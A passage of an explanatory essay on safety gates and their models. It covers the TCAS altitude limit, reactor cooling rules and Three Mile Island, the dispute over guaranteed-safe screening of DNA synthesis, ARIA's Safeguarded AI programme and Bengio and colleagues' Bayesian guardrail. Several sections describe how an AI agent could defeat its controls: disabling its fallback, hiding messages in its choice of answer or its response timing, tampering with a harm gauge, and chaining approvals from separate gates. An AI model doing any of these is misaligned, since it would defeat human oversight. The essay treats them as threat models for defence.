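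MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the investigators. It used the same definition of a near collision and the same pilot delays, five and three seconds, as the ACAS X proofs. Allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 65% with TCAS and by more than 90% with ACAS X.

The NTSB's findings on the probable cause of the accident began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, and included heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. The NTSB listed the limits of the alerting systems only as a contributing factor. In Parker's terms, the altitude limit is part of TCAS's context of use, since below that altitude TCAS no longer serves the purpose of telling pilots how to avoid a collision. Investigators asked five of the airline's pilots at what altitude TCAS stops giving those instructions,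 and only one knew.

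## Reactor cooling analysis and Three Mile Island

TCAS gave the airliner's crew no instructions because its designers had excluded low altitudes. A gap in what engineers had analyzed also contributed to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst in the history of US commercial nuclear power. A designer can narrow the actions a model covers, the outcomes it predicts and the kinds of errors it can make. The safety analysis for American reactors had to predict only a few outcomes, and regulators limited the kinds of errors it could make by making it deliberately pessimistic. But its list of actions left out the one that ruined the reactor.

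### What the rule requires

In most American reactors, the fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long metal tubes, called *cladding*. Water flows past the tubes and carries away the heat. After the nuclear reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying and producing heat. If the water escapes in a *loss-of-coolant accident*, the fuel can overheat even after the reactor has shut down. Each plant has an emergency system to pump in more water.

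In 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted a rule for judging whether this system is good enough. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), still enforces the rule, which is section 50.46 of the federal regulations on energy. The government's online edition of the regulations, the eCFR, prints it as *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The plant's owner must calculate what would happen after various pipe breaks and show that the results stay within three numerical limits:

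- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The cladding's reaction with water or steam produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the cooling must last as long as the fuel needs it.

The first two limits are proxies for a simpler aim. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the cladding to stay intact enough to hold the pellets in separate rods, because a heap of loose pellets would be hard to cool. The Commission accepted that some tubes would swell and burst. In AI terms, the limits are safety predicates. A model can satisfy the rule without predicting what the repairs would cost or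 when the plant could run again.

### Pessimistic and realistic models

At first, owners could use only one kind of model, which had to follow an appendix to the rule. An NRC paper on decay heat counts about 40 required or acceptable features in it. Many of them make the calculated accident worse than a real one would probably be. Under the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, the owner must assume, among other things, that:

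- the reactor has been running continuously at 102% of its licensed power, unless the owner can justify a smaller allowance for instrument error;
- the decay of fission products gives off 1.2 times as much heat as a 1971 standard predicts;
- hot cladding never runs short of steam to react with;
- the most damaging single failure of emergency cooling equipment has already happened.

The first two assumptions together add about 22% to the heat from fission products (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). The owner must also analyze breaks of many sizes, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe with water pouring from both ends.

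One formula for heat transfer in such a model turned out to be too optimistic under some conditions, but models that the NRC had approved before October 17, 1988 could keep it. They lose this permission once other changes lower the calculated peak temperature by 50 °F or more, because the pessimism elsewhere in the model may then no longer make up for the formula. Parker's account allows errors that offset each other in this way. The rule is stricter about errors that owners discover later. Their sizes are added regardless of direction, so if one correction raises the calculated peak by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the total is 60 °F. Any total above 50 °F counts as significant, and the owner must report it within 30 days.

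After more than a decade of further research, the NRC (1988) amended the rule to allow a second kind of model, which has to describe the accident realistically. The plant's owner compares the model with experiments, estimates its uncertainty and shows a "high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. The rule doesn't say how high that probability must be. Suppose a realistic model puts the peak temperature at 1,700 °F, and the experiments suggest that the true figure is very unlikely to be more than 300 °F higher. The plant passes with 200 °F to spare. A pessimistic model of the same plant might give 2,150 °F, and nobody could tell from that number how much of it came from pessimistic assumptions.

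The realistic model is closer to Parker's reliability standard, and the pessimistic one is closer to a sound over-approximation, though nobody has proved it sound. The pessimistic model has an advantage when some of the physics is still unknown. In the early 1980s, experiments showed that used fuel can crumble during an accident and settle into the swollen part of a tube, which concentrates the heat there. The NRC found that the safety margin in the old calculations more than made up for this.

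But a safety margin in a heat calculation can't make up for everything. In a 2006 test in Norway on very heavily used fuel, a large amount of crumbled fuel escaped through the burst cladding. Assuming a higher temperature doesn't predict where loose fuel will go. Other research found that cladding that has absorbed hydrogen can turn brittle even within the temperature and oxidation limits. The NRC's staff concluded in 2015 that escaping fuel was not an imminent safety concern for operating reactors.

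The rule is still in force in late 2026, but in July the NRC proposed adding a voluntary alternative that would treat the largest and least likely breaks less strictly. Its chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the turn of the year, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### The accident

The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, with a malfunction in the part of the plant that removes heat from the reactor's cooling water. John Kemeny, who led the official investigation, called it an "extremely small and unimportant malfunction" in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* (1979). Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened to lower it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open,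 and water kept escaping through it.

The emergency system started pumping in water, as designed. But as Physics Today noted in its account of the investigation, the operators didn't realize the system was losing coolant. They judged how much water it held by the level in a tank called the pressurizer, which had the relief valve at its top. The tank's level really was high, because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water up into the tank and out through the valve. The correct reading therefore misled the operators about the reactor, where water was running low.

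Other instruments gave the operators little help in correcting the mistake. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the control panel showed the pressure and temperature but did not directly indicate that the combination meant the water was boiling. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They believed the system held too much water, so they sharply reduced the emergency flow.

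Later the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators shut them down as well. According to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, a large steam bubble formed at the top of the reactor vessel and kept water from flowing through the core. About half the fuel melted before the flow returned. Hot cladding reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which burned or exploded within the first 10 hours and raised the pressure in the containment building by 28 pounds per square inch.

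The building kept most of the radioactive material inside. The Commission cited an estimate of 0.7 additional cancer deaths, on average, among the two million people living within 50 miles. It put the financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion.

### What the licensing analysis had covered

| | Licensing analysis | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| How water escaped | A broken pipe | A relief valve stuck open |
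| Emergency cooling | Works, apart from the worst single equipment failure | Worked until the operators cut it back |
| Time to respond | Very short in the large breaks that received most attention | Long enough for people to intervene |
| Hydrogen in the containment building | Not significant for weeks after a large break | Enough to burn or explode within 10 hours |

The rule requires calculations for breaks of different sizes, including small ones, and a small break in a pipe can drain water as fast as a stuck valve. But the Commission found that regulators and the industry had become preoccupied with large breaks, and assumed that if a plant could handle those, they needn't worry about analyzing lesser accidents. This would be reasonable if a bigger leak were always more dangerous and everything else stayed the same, but the size of a leak also affects what people do. A large break is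 hardest on the equipment, but it develops so quickly that automatic systems have to respond, and operators have little chance to interfere. A small break gives them time to help or to make things worse.

The analysis also assumed that one part of the emergency system had failed, but not that operators would turn down the parts that worked. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's division of systems safety, told the Commission that people had regarded the operator as a force for good, so that "if you discounted him, it was a measure of conservatism". Leaving the operators out is conservative only if nothing they do can cause harm, so a sound over-approximation has to include their harmful actions too.

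The limit of this kind of pessimism can be written down. Let C be the set of scenarios that the owner analyzes. For each scenario c in C, let T(c) be the peak temperature the cladding would really reach and T̂(c) the peak in the model. If the model is pessimistic and the plant passes, then

T(c) ≤ T̂(c) ≤ 2,200 °F for every c in C.

This puts no limit on T(c) for a scenario outside C. More padding raises T̂(c) for the scenarios already in C but doesn't add new ones. An extra 22% of decay heat in a calculation with working pumps can't represent what happens when someone turns the pumps down.

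The analysis fell short more in the actions it covered than in its physics. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on through the early stages. The equipment could have coped with the leak. The hydrogen did not show that the estimate of several weeks was wrong, because that estimate was for a different accident, a large break with emergency cooling.

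Uncertain physics became a problem once the core was badly damaged. Over the following weekend, NRC officials wrongly feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel was about to explode. When the Commission later tried to work out what a full meltdown would have done, it came close to the limits of engineering knowledge about how molten fuel interacts with steel, concrete and water. Its calculations suggested that the building and the rock beneath would probably have contained most of the radioactivity, but it couldn't be certain. When the operators took the plant outside the analyzed scenarios, they also took it into conditions that nobody could model well.

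### A warning 13 months earlier

A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the company that supplied the reactor, had already noticed the missing action. He had studied an earlier accident in which operators mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. In a memo written 13 months before Three Mile Island, he warned that the same mistake could be very serious under other circumstances and urged the company to give operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the Commission, stressed in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that experts had analyzed and predicted this type of accident before it happened, although he agreed that small breaks needed more attention.

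This limits how far the accident supports the collapse argument. The argument depends on actions that nobody can list in advance, but at least one engineer had listed this one, and the people responsible for the operators' instructions hadn't acted on it. Engineers could have included the action without a complete model of the plant, by adding one yes-or-no fact to the existing calculation (whether the emergency cooling is on) and assuming that operators might change it. SLAM adds facts in much the same way when it checks a driver, but it can find them in the source code, while reactor engineers had to learn this fact from an accident report.

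Every plant would fail an analysis that let the operators do anything, because the fuel in any reactor of this type will overheat if they turn off the cooling for long enough. That result would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between designs. Engineers can make it impossible to turn off the cooling in dangerous conditions, for example by locking the controls while the water is close to boiling. They can also make the action unlikely, which is most of what the Commission recommended. It wanted extensive study of combinations of small failures, operators who understood the plant well enough to respond to them, and clearer instruments. Its members all agreed that a few fairly inexpensive changes to the control room could have made the accident much easier to manage.

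The Commission didn't ask anyone to model the whole plant and its staff, or claim that the wider list would be complete. It explored several ways one more thing could have gone wrong, and acknowledged that others might think of worse ones. It warned that even if the industry made every recommended change, an accident as serious as this one could happen again, so local authorities needed emergency plans for a range of accidents.

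Training and better instruments work when the operators want to protect the reactor and only need to know how. They protect less well against an AI agent that pursues some other goal or searches for actions its gate will allow. The emergency cooling corresponds to the agent's fallback. A gate that approves an action because the fallback can take over afterwards depends on the fallback still being available. If the agent can change the fallback's settings, revoke its access or use up its power supply, the gate's model has to record whether the fallback still works and predict how each action affects it. If the model can't do this, the designer has to put the fallback where the agent can't reach it.

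## Screening synthetic DNA: a dispute over guaranteed safe AI

The reactor analysis left an important action off its list. A gate on a DNA synthesizer is less likely to have this problem. The machine builds DNA to order, and every order is a sequence written in four chemical letters, so the list of possible orders is complete from the start. There are about 10^602 sequences of 1,000 letters alone, and the hard part is predicting which sequences are dangerous.

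An AI that designed a new virus would still need a way to have the virus made, so the DNA synthesizer has become a standard example in arguments about guarantees. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI that provably meets its requirements is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence, and that AI will soon make the proofs feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues also hoped for proofs that the risk from a synthesized sequence stays below a set limit.

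Andrew Dickson disputed both proposals in 2024. Nora Ammann, who was helping to run a British government research programme based on Dalrymple's ideas, replied to him and other critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. They disagreed mainly about how much of the world a safety model has to contain.

### A simulation of the body

Dickson began by arguing that a proof applies to a system of symbols, so it guarantees something about a model and not about the world. His example was the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. Their proof didn't cover the landing, or even rule out a defective transistor stopping the software.

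He thought biology was far harder than a landing. He argued that the only way to predict precisely how a new virus will affect someone is to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation followed one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed data on the body's starting state. A project at Google had spent years mapping about a millionth of one human brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data.

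Dickson's claim applies the collapse argument to medicine. To predict a virus's effects *precisely*, a model has to include every feature of the body, because any of them might change those effects. But a gate only has to block or allow the order, which doesn't require that precision.

Dickson also thought the proponents were promising failure rates of zero when they could offer at most a rough estimate. Ammann replied that a proof can also set an upper limit on the probability of a failure. For a synthesizer, that limit would have to be very low, because the risk adds up over many orders.

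### Checking whether a virus can enter a cell

Ammann agreed that nobody could predict how many times an infected person will cough. She proposed a narrower check of whether a virus can get into a human cell, which it must do to infect someone. The check pairs every protein that the virus's genes code for with every protein on the outer membrane of human cells. For each pair, it models a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius and determines whether the viral protein could help the virus enter. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect a human.

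In symbols, let P(s) be the set of proteins that sequence s codes for and M the set of proteins on human cell membranes. Let E(p, m) be 0 if the model rules out entry through the pair p and m, and 1 otherwise. The gate allows s only if

E(p, m) = 0 for every p in P(s) and every m in M.

With 30 viral proteins and 5,000 membrane proteins, to pick round numbers, the gate needs 150,000 small models instead of one model of trillions of cells. If the virus can't enter, the rest of the body doesn't matter. This is a real answer to Dickson's demand for a full simulation, and it follows the same logic as the driver check. But three biological claims have to be true before the logic applies to a synthesizer:

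1. Every dangerous sequence does its harm by letting a virus into human cells.
2. Whenever a virus can enter a cell, at least one pair of proteins in the check would allow it.
3. The model never rules out a pair that really would allow entry.

### Harms the check would miss

The first claim is false for dangerous DNA in general. A gene for a toxin can do harm without a virus, and a virus that kills crops or cattle never has to enter a human cell. Dickson mentioned another case, DNA that someone inserts directly into a person's cells. Ammann claimed only that the check could rule out human infection, so these cases don't refute his claim, but a synthesizer's safeguards need to cover them too. Its designers could add a separate predicate and model for each route to harm, but they would then have to know that their list of routes was complete.

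The gate also has to account for what customers might do with the DNA after they receive it. Ammann's fuller plan covers whatever people could make from a sequence with ordinary bench-top work. An order is a little like the timer in the rain-and-button example, because its danger depends on later steps that the gate won't detect.

The second claim may fail if two viral proteins work only in combination, or if a virus attaches to something other than a protein. The modellers could widen the check to include pairs of viral proteins. Thirty proteins form 435 pairs, and testing each pair against 5,000 membrane proteins takes about 2.2 million more models. That may be feasible, but the modellers still need a biological reason to stop at pairs.

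The third claim concerns errors in the model. Suppose entry requires two proteins to bind with a strength of at least τ. If the model's predicted strength is never wrong by more than e, the gate can avoid all misses by blocking every pair with a predicted strength of τ − e or higher. But the limit e has to hold for every protein anyone could order, including proteins unlike any that biologists have studied.

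Tests can't establish such a limit. A model that misses 1% of the dangerous pairs has about a 5% chance of catching all 300 in a random sample. Real tests would provide even weaker evidence, because the dangerous pairs available for testing come from known viruses, and an AI trying to get past the gate would look for new ones. SLAM could prove from a driver's source code that a statement had no effect on the lock. Ammann offered no comparable proof for a pair of proteins, and presented her proposal as an illustration of something too hard for current technology.

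### A gate that blocks nearly everything

Ammann acknowledged that her check would block some helpful gene therapies, because these treatments have to get a gene into a patient's cells, which is what the check is meant to detect. Many useful drugs also bind to proteins on cell membranes. The check can raise a false alarm on these products even when the model is right that they can enter a cell or bind to it, because they may still be good for the patient.

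Errors in the model would add false alarms, and the risk of one grows with each comparison because a sequence has to pass them all. Suppose the model wrongly flags one harmless pair in 100,000, and the errors are independent. A harmless sequence with 30 proteins then has only a 22% chance of passing all 150,000 comparisons. If the model wrongly flags one pair in a million, the chance rises to 86%. Real errors would not be independent, but a gate with this many comparisons still needs an extremely low error rate per comparison.

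Ammann suggested a second stage to recover the useful sequences. Scientists would build a collection of antibodies that each neutralize one of the flagged proteins. The synthesizer would refuse a flagged sequence only if nobody could find an antibody for its protein. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies on site, and a monitoring network would read DNA from the environment to detect threats early.

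This makes the gate more useful, but it changes what the model has to predict. In the first stage, the gate blocks anything that might enter a cell. In the second, it allows some things that can enter, assuming people will detect an outbreak and treat it in time. Whether they can depends on factories, hospitals and the behaviour of whoever releases the virus. The narrow model of a patch of membrane was enough only while the designers were willing to block the gene therapies.

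Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, considers this kind of problem fatal. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations can feasibly be both sound and non-vacuous, meaning that they allow something useful. He called the whole approach vaporware and asked for a demonstration instead of more papers.

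His claim is too strong in general, although nobody has yet shown that it is wrong for DNA. Static Driver Verifier passed thousands of checks on working drivers, and the aircraft proofs allow useful advisories. He would probably count both as the kind of well-understood, closed domain that he thinks suits the approach. He complained that proponents cite such domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite general AI to argue that guarantees are necessary.

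He also argued that monitoring an AI system while it runs, which he supports, would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal that it isn't. With a DNA synthesizer, however, monitoring might not reveal the error until someone has been infected.

### A list of approved sequences

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of both papers that Dickson criticized, said that he had never wanted a machine to predict which sequences are safe. He wanted a biosafety board to approve a list of sequences, and a gate that lets an AI make nothing else. A third option is to ban a list of known pathogens. The designs differ in what people must know to build them:

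| The gate | What people must know | What it misses | What it blocks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks known pathogens | Which known sequences are dangerous | New pathogens | Little |
| Blocks anything that might let a virus into a human cell | Every way a virus could enter | Other kinds of harm, and entry the model wrongly rules out | Some gene therapies and drugs |
| Allows only approved sequences | That each approved sequence is safe | Any mistakes by the board | Every safe sequence not yet approved |

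Omohundro's gate compares an order with a list and contains no model of biology. Engineers can prove that a program makes this comparison correctly, but they also have to stop anyone from tampering with the machine. Dickson asked how people could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. In reply, Ammann proposed combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

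The board still has to judge sequences, but only the ones that people want to make. It can take months over each and reject whatever it doesn't understand. This avoids the collapse argument well when people need a limited number of known products, but it works badly for research, where the point is often to make a sequence that nobody has made before. If an AI proposes thousands of new sequences a day, the board will need a model to screen them, or researchers will face very long waits.

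### Known physics and an open world

Omohundro also replied to Dickson's claim that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete rules. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known laws cover everything in ordinary human experience. These laws are the Standard Model, which describes particles and most of their forces, and Einstein's theory of gravity. They hold at energies up to about 10^11 electron volts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10. If Carroll is right, a virus can't harm anyone by a process outside known physics.

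The laws can sometimes give a guarantee without a simulation. Omohundro's example was a weight on an ideal spring. If the weight has mass m, velocity v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, its total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. The distance can therefore never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight moves. Nobody has to calculate its path. The aircraft proofs used a similar shortcut when they tracked only the lowest path a pilot could fly.

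This weakens Dickson's case for simulating a body, because a proof may need only a limit on what the body can do. But knowing the fundamental laws doesn't provide that limit. Energy is conserved in both healthy and infected cells, so we can't use its conservation to distinguish them. A proof about infection needs a different quantity that a harmless virus can't push past a known threshold. Viral entry is a candidate, and Ammann's three biological claims describe what people would have to know about it. In practice, biologists learn such facts from experiments on cells rather than from the Standard Model.

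Ammann quotes a more general objection from Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, who wrote that safety in an open world can't be proved "because it relies on perfect epistemic uncertainty quantification, which is impossible." *Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty due to ignorance rather than chance. In the DNA example, it includes uncertainty about the error limit e. To prove that the gate has no misses, people have to know how wrong their model could be about proteins they have never seen.

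Ammann responded that a safety specification can list the states a particular system must avoid, or require only that a fallback can still take over, without defining safety as a whole. That makes the specification simpler, but Dietterich's objection also applies to the model. The claim that a fallback will work is itself a claim about the world. Once a virus is spreading, no controller can switch the laboratory back to a safe state, so the gate has to make the right decision before the machine makes the DNA.

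Dietterich's objection still allows for some useful proofs. Engineers can prove that a system is safe if certain assumptions hold, then argue about the assumptions separately. Ammann considers this an advantage because the assumptions are written down where other people can check them. But such a proof can't show that the list of assumptions is complete, which Dietterich says an open world would require.

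### The limits that proponents accept

Ammann restricts the approach more than some of its critics suggest. It suits well-understood fields that chaotic dynamics don't dominate, such as electricity grids and supply chains. It doesn't suit problems that depend on what particular people do, unless their actions average out. For example, a grid operator can forecast the demand from a million homes without knowing when any one person will boil a kettle. Ammann also excludes safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

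She also requires that the AI be unable to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, though it may be dangerous enough to help people cause large-scale harm. An AI that could exploit such principles might act in ways that a model based on known physics doesn't allow for. The gate can't check this requirement, so people need other evidence that the AI meets it.

Ammann proposes limiting what an AI can convey to the people who read its answers, which requires no model of psychology. An AI could hide a message in its choice among several correct answers. If the verifier also proves that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. But 20 such answers could convey the six-digit code from the keypad example. One reader suggested limiting the total number of bits, but noted that nobody knows a safe limit and that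 an AI could also send a message through how long it takes to answer. The method also excludes most of what people ask agents to do, since an email or a business plan has no single correct version.

The collapse argument doesn't apply to the systems these limits allow. It begins with an agent that might do anything, and Ammann doesn't propose to give a dangerous AI that freedom. A power grid controller has a short list of commands, and its designers can state the context of use as precisely as the Hurricane Center can, so its model has to be right about far less than the whole world.

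Ammann's limits on these methods amount to a concession about open-ended agents. She excludes tasks that use natural language or depend on how particular people respond, and an agent that browses the web and writes to strangers does both. She doesn't claim that a model of such an agent's surroundings would have to be correct about everything, but she offers no smaller model that would be adequate and advises using these methods elsewhere.

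She does expect the approach to become fairly general in another way, as people build many narrow applications with the same tools. This could work if each AI stays inside its own application. But if a single agent had access to all of them, one gate might approve an order for DNA, another a delivery and a third some work in an automated laboratory. Each approval could be correct according to that gate's own model, even though the three actions together produce something dangerous. Catching this would require a model of how the actions combine.

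### What ARIA built and what it dropped

The obvious place to produce the demonstration Hatfield-Dodds demanded was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme, which started in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing and checking world models, AI systems trained to use the tools, and applications.

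For the first part, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active. They aim to develop a language in which people can "soundly over approximate" many kinds of system. Fernando Rosas, a co-author of *AI in a vat*, leads one of the projects. For the applications, nine British teams began work on quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of those chains.

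ARIA cancelled the main grant for the second part, a single award of £18 million with a bid deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills without a special project. ARIA moved the money to the tools. It later also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems, though it let existing projects finish, and turned to cybersecurity.

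The agency originally hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gate instead of a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that events have disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan she wrote as programme director in May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on such gates has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI. These reasons concern timing and politics, and neither document says that sound models of the physical world proved impossible. But with the second round cancelled, the programme is less likely to find out whether such models are possible.

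By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The charge of vaporware has held up least well in software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its AI, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected modelling and specification to remain the harder problems. Compiled code avoids much of the modelling because the code itself determines what the program will do.

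DNA screening has had no comparable success. Ammann's revised plan lists 39 example applications, including epidemiology and clinical trials, but not DNA screening. She suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models of complex subjects, such as epidemics and the climate, for consistency instead of correctness. But a model of how viruses enter cells could be internally consistent and still miss a dangerous virus.

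## A guardrail that estimates only the probability of harm

If biologists can't tell which model of viral entry is right, a gate could use several models and block an order when any plausible one predicts harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out conditions under which such a gate, called a guardrail, is safe. The guardrail calculates one number for each proposed action, an upper limit on the probability of harm, where harm means a violation of the safety specification. If the number exceeds a threshold C that people have chosen, the guardrail blocks the action.

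This is the purest form of the narrowing reply, because the gate's output doesn't include how the harm would happen or what else the action would do. Developers don't have to write down a safety rule, as long as the data contain information about harm. The paper leaves how to collect such data to future work.

### Hypotheses and their weights

Although the output is narrow, the gate calculates it from a list of *hypotheses*, each of which is a whole world model. A hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible set of observations, and it also gives a probability of harm for each action. Before any data arrive, each hypothesis τ has a *prior probability* P(τ). Once the data D are in, Bayes' rule gives its *posterior probability*:

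P(τ | D) = P(τ) P_τ(D) / (the sum of P(τ′) P_τ′(D) over every hypothesis τ′ on the list).

Here P_τ(D) is the probability of the data under hypothesis τ. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if the data were more probable under it than under the other hypotheses.

Suppose an agent asks to open a flood barrier a few hours before high water. Opening it will cause harm if the barrier can't close again in time. Three hypotheses are left, and they differ only about the barrier's motor.

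| Hypothesis | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The motor works | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The motor is slow | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| The motor has failed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.0090 |

The last column adds up to about 0.012, which is the average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors. A more cautious gate could use the worst prediction, 0.02, among hypotheses with a posterior above 0.05. If it also counted hypotheses with posteriors down to 0.005, the worst prediction would be 0.9. With C set at 0.05, the first two methods let the agent open the barrier, which is a miss if the motor has failed. The third method blocks the action, which is a false alarm if the motor works.

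### A bound for independent data

The first bound rests on four assumptions:

1. The hypotheses can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.
2. The true hypothesis is on the list, with a prior above zero.
3. No two hypotheses give the same probabilities to all observations.
4. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

Under these assumptions, the posterior of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, so at some point it overtakes every rival for good. After that point, the gate can pick the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior and harm, and use that hypothesis's probability of harm as its limit. Write w(τ) for the posterior of τ, h(τ) for its probability of harm, τ* for the truth and τ̃ for the hypothesis the gate picks. Then

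w(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*).

The first step holds because the truth has the largest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the true probability of harm is no greater than the gate's estimate. In the barrier example, the gate would pick the failed motor and use 0.9 as its estimate.

The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough, but it doesn't specify how much. Evidence builds up slowly when harm is rare. Suppose an action really causes harm once in 100 uses, and the rival hypothesis is that it causes harm once in 1,000. On average, it takes about 330 uses to shift the odds 100-fold towards the truth. If both rates are a thousand times smaller, it takes about 330,000. A gate that blocks the action also stops this evidence from arriving.

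The fourth assumption is unrealistic for most agents. As an agent learns, it changes its actions, and this changes the distribution of the data.

### A bound for dependent data

The second bound drops the third and fourth assumptions but keeps the first two. Each hypothesis now assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, and the observations can depend on one another in any way. The true hypothesis may never become more probable than its rivals. For example, if two hypotheses disagree only about the first observation, later data can't distinguish them. But Bengio and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis's posterior probability is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that this posterior ever drops below δ times the prior is at most δ. If the prior is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the posterior never drops below 0.005.

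The proof uses the inverse of the posterior probability of the truth, which never rises on average. The paper compares it to a share price that isn't expected to go up. If such a share had more than a 5% chance of rising 20-fold, people could make money on average by buying it and waiting for the rise.

The gate ranks the hypotheses by posterior. It keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it, and then uses the highest probability of harm in the set it has kept. For the three motors, these fractions are 1, 0.091 and 0.01. The gate therefore keeps two hypotheses if α is 0.05 and all three if α is 0.005. If α is less than δP(τ*), then with probability at least 1−δ the truth stays in the set forever, and

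h(τ*) ≤ the largest h(τ) in the set,

for every action at every time.

A test on typical actions can't give this guarantee, because an agent may search for actions whose risk the gate underestimates. No such actions exist while the truth is in the set. The risk δ covers the whole run, so it doesn't grow with each action, but the permitted harm still adds up because each approved action can carry a small risk.

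To choose α, the designer has to know how small the true hypothesis's prior might be. A common kind of prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit in its description. A true hypothesis 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text, would then have a prior near 10^−301, and α would have to be smaller still. The gate would keep a wrong hypothesis of the same length until the data had shifted the odds against it by a factor of about 10^302. In the earlier example of harm once in 100 uses, that would take about 50,000 uses instead of 330. The paper doesn't work out this consequence, but it follows from the theorem. The more a hypothesis has to describe, the longer the gate must keep wrong ones, and the more false alarms they can cause.

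Keeping several hypotheses also helps when people can't tell real harm from recorded harm. Suppose the data on floods come from a water gauge. Under one hypothesis, harm occurs when water enters the town, and under another, it occurs when the gauge records water there. While the gauge works, no data can favour either hypothesis, so a gate with a small enough α keeps both. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the gauge as harm, the gate can block an agent's first attempt to tamper with it. But if the gauge ever fails, its readings will count as evidence for the wrong hypothesis.

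### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the gates on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten random bits, and the machine has a secret list of ten more. All 1,024 possible secret lists have the same prior probability. An arm's average reward is the number of places where both lists have a 1, and individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set the limit at the expected average reward of the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 turns or if the gate rejects every arm.

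Even a gate with access to the secret list loses some reward. An arm whose average equals the limit explodes half the time. For a risk of at most 0.1 per turn, an arm's average must be at least 1.28 below the limit, and for a risk of at most 0.01, at least 2.33 below. A gate without the list loses more reward because it also rejects arms that are safe enough. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each gate.

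| Gate | What happened |
|---|---|
| Knows the secret list | Almost no explosions when C was small enough, but many at C = 0.1 |
| Uses the average over hypotheses | No explosions at small C, frequent ones at larger C, and generally less reward than the gate that knew the list |
| Uses the worst kept hypothesis, α near 1 | Few rejections and frequent explosions |
| Uses the worst kept hypothesis, α near 0 | Almost every action rejected, with few explosions and little reward |
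| Uses the bound for independent data | About as cautious as with α near 0 |

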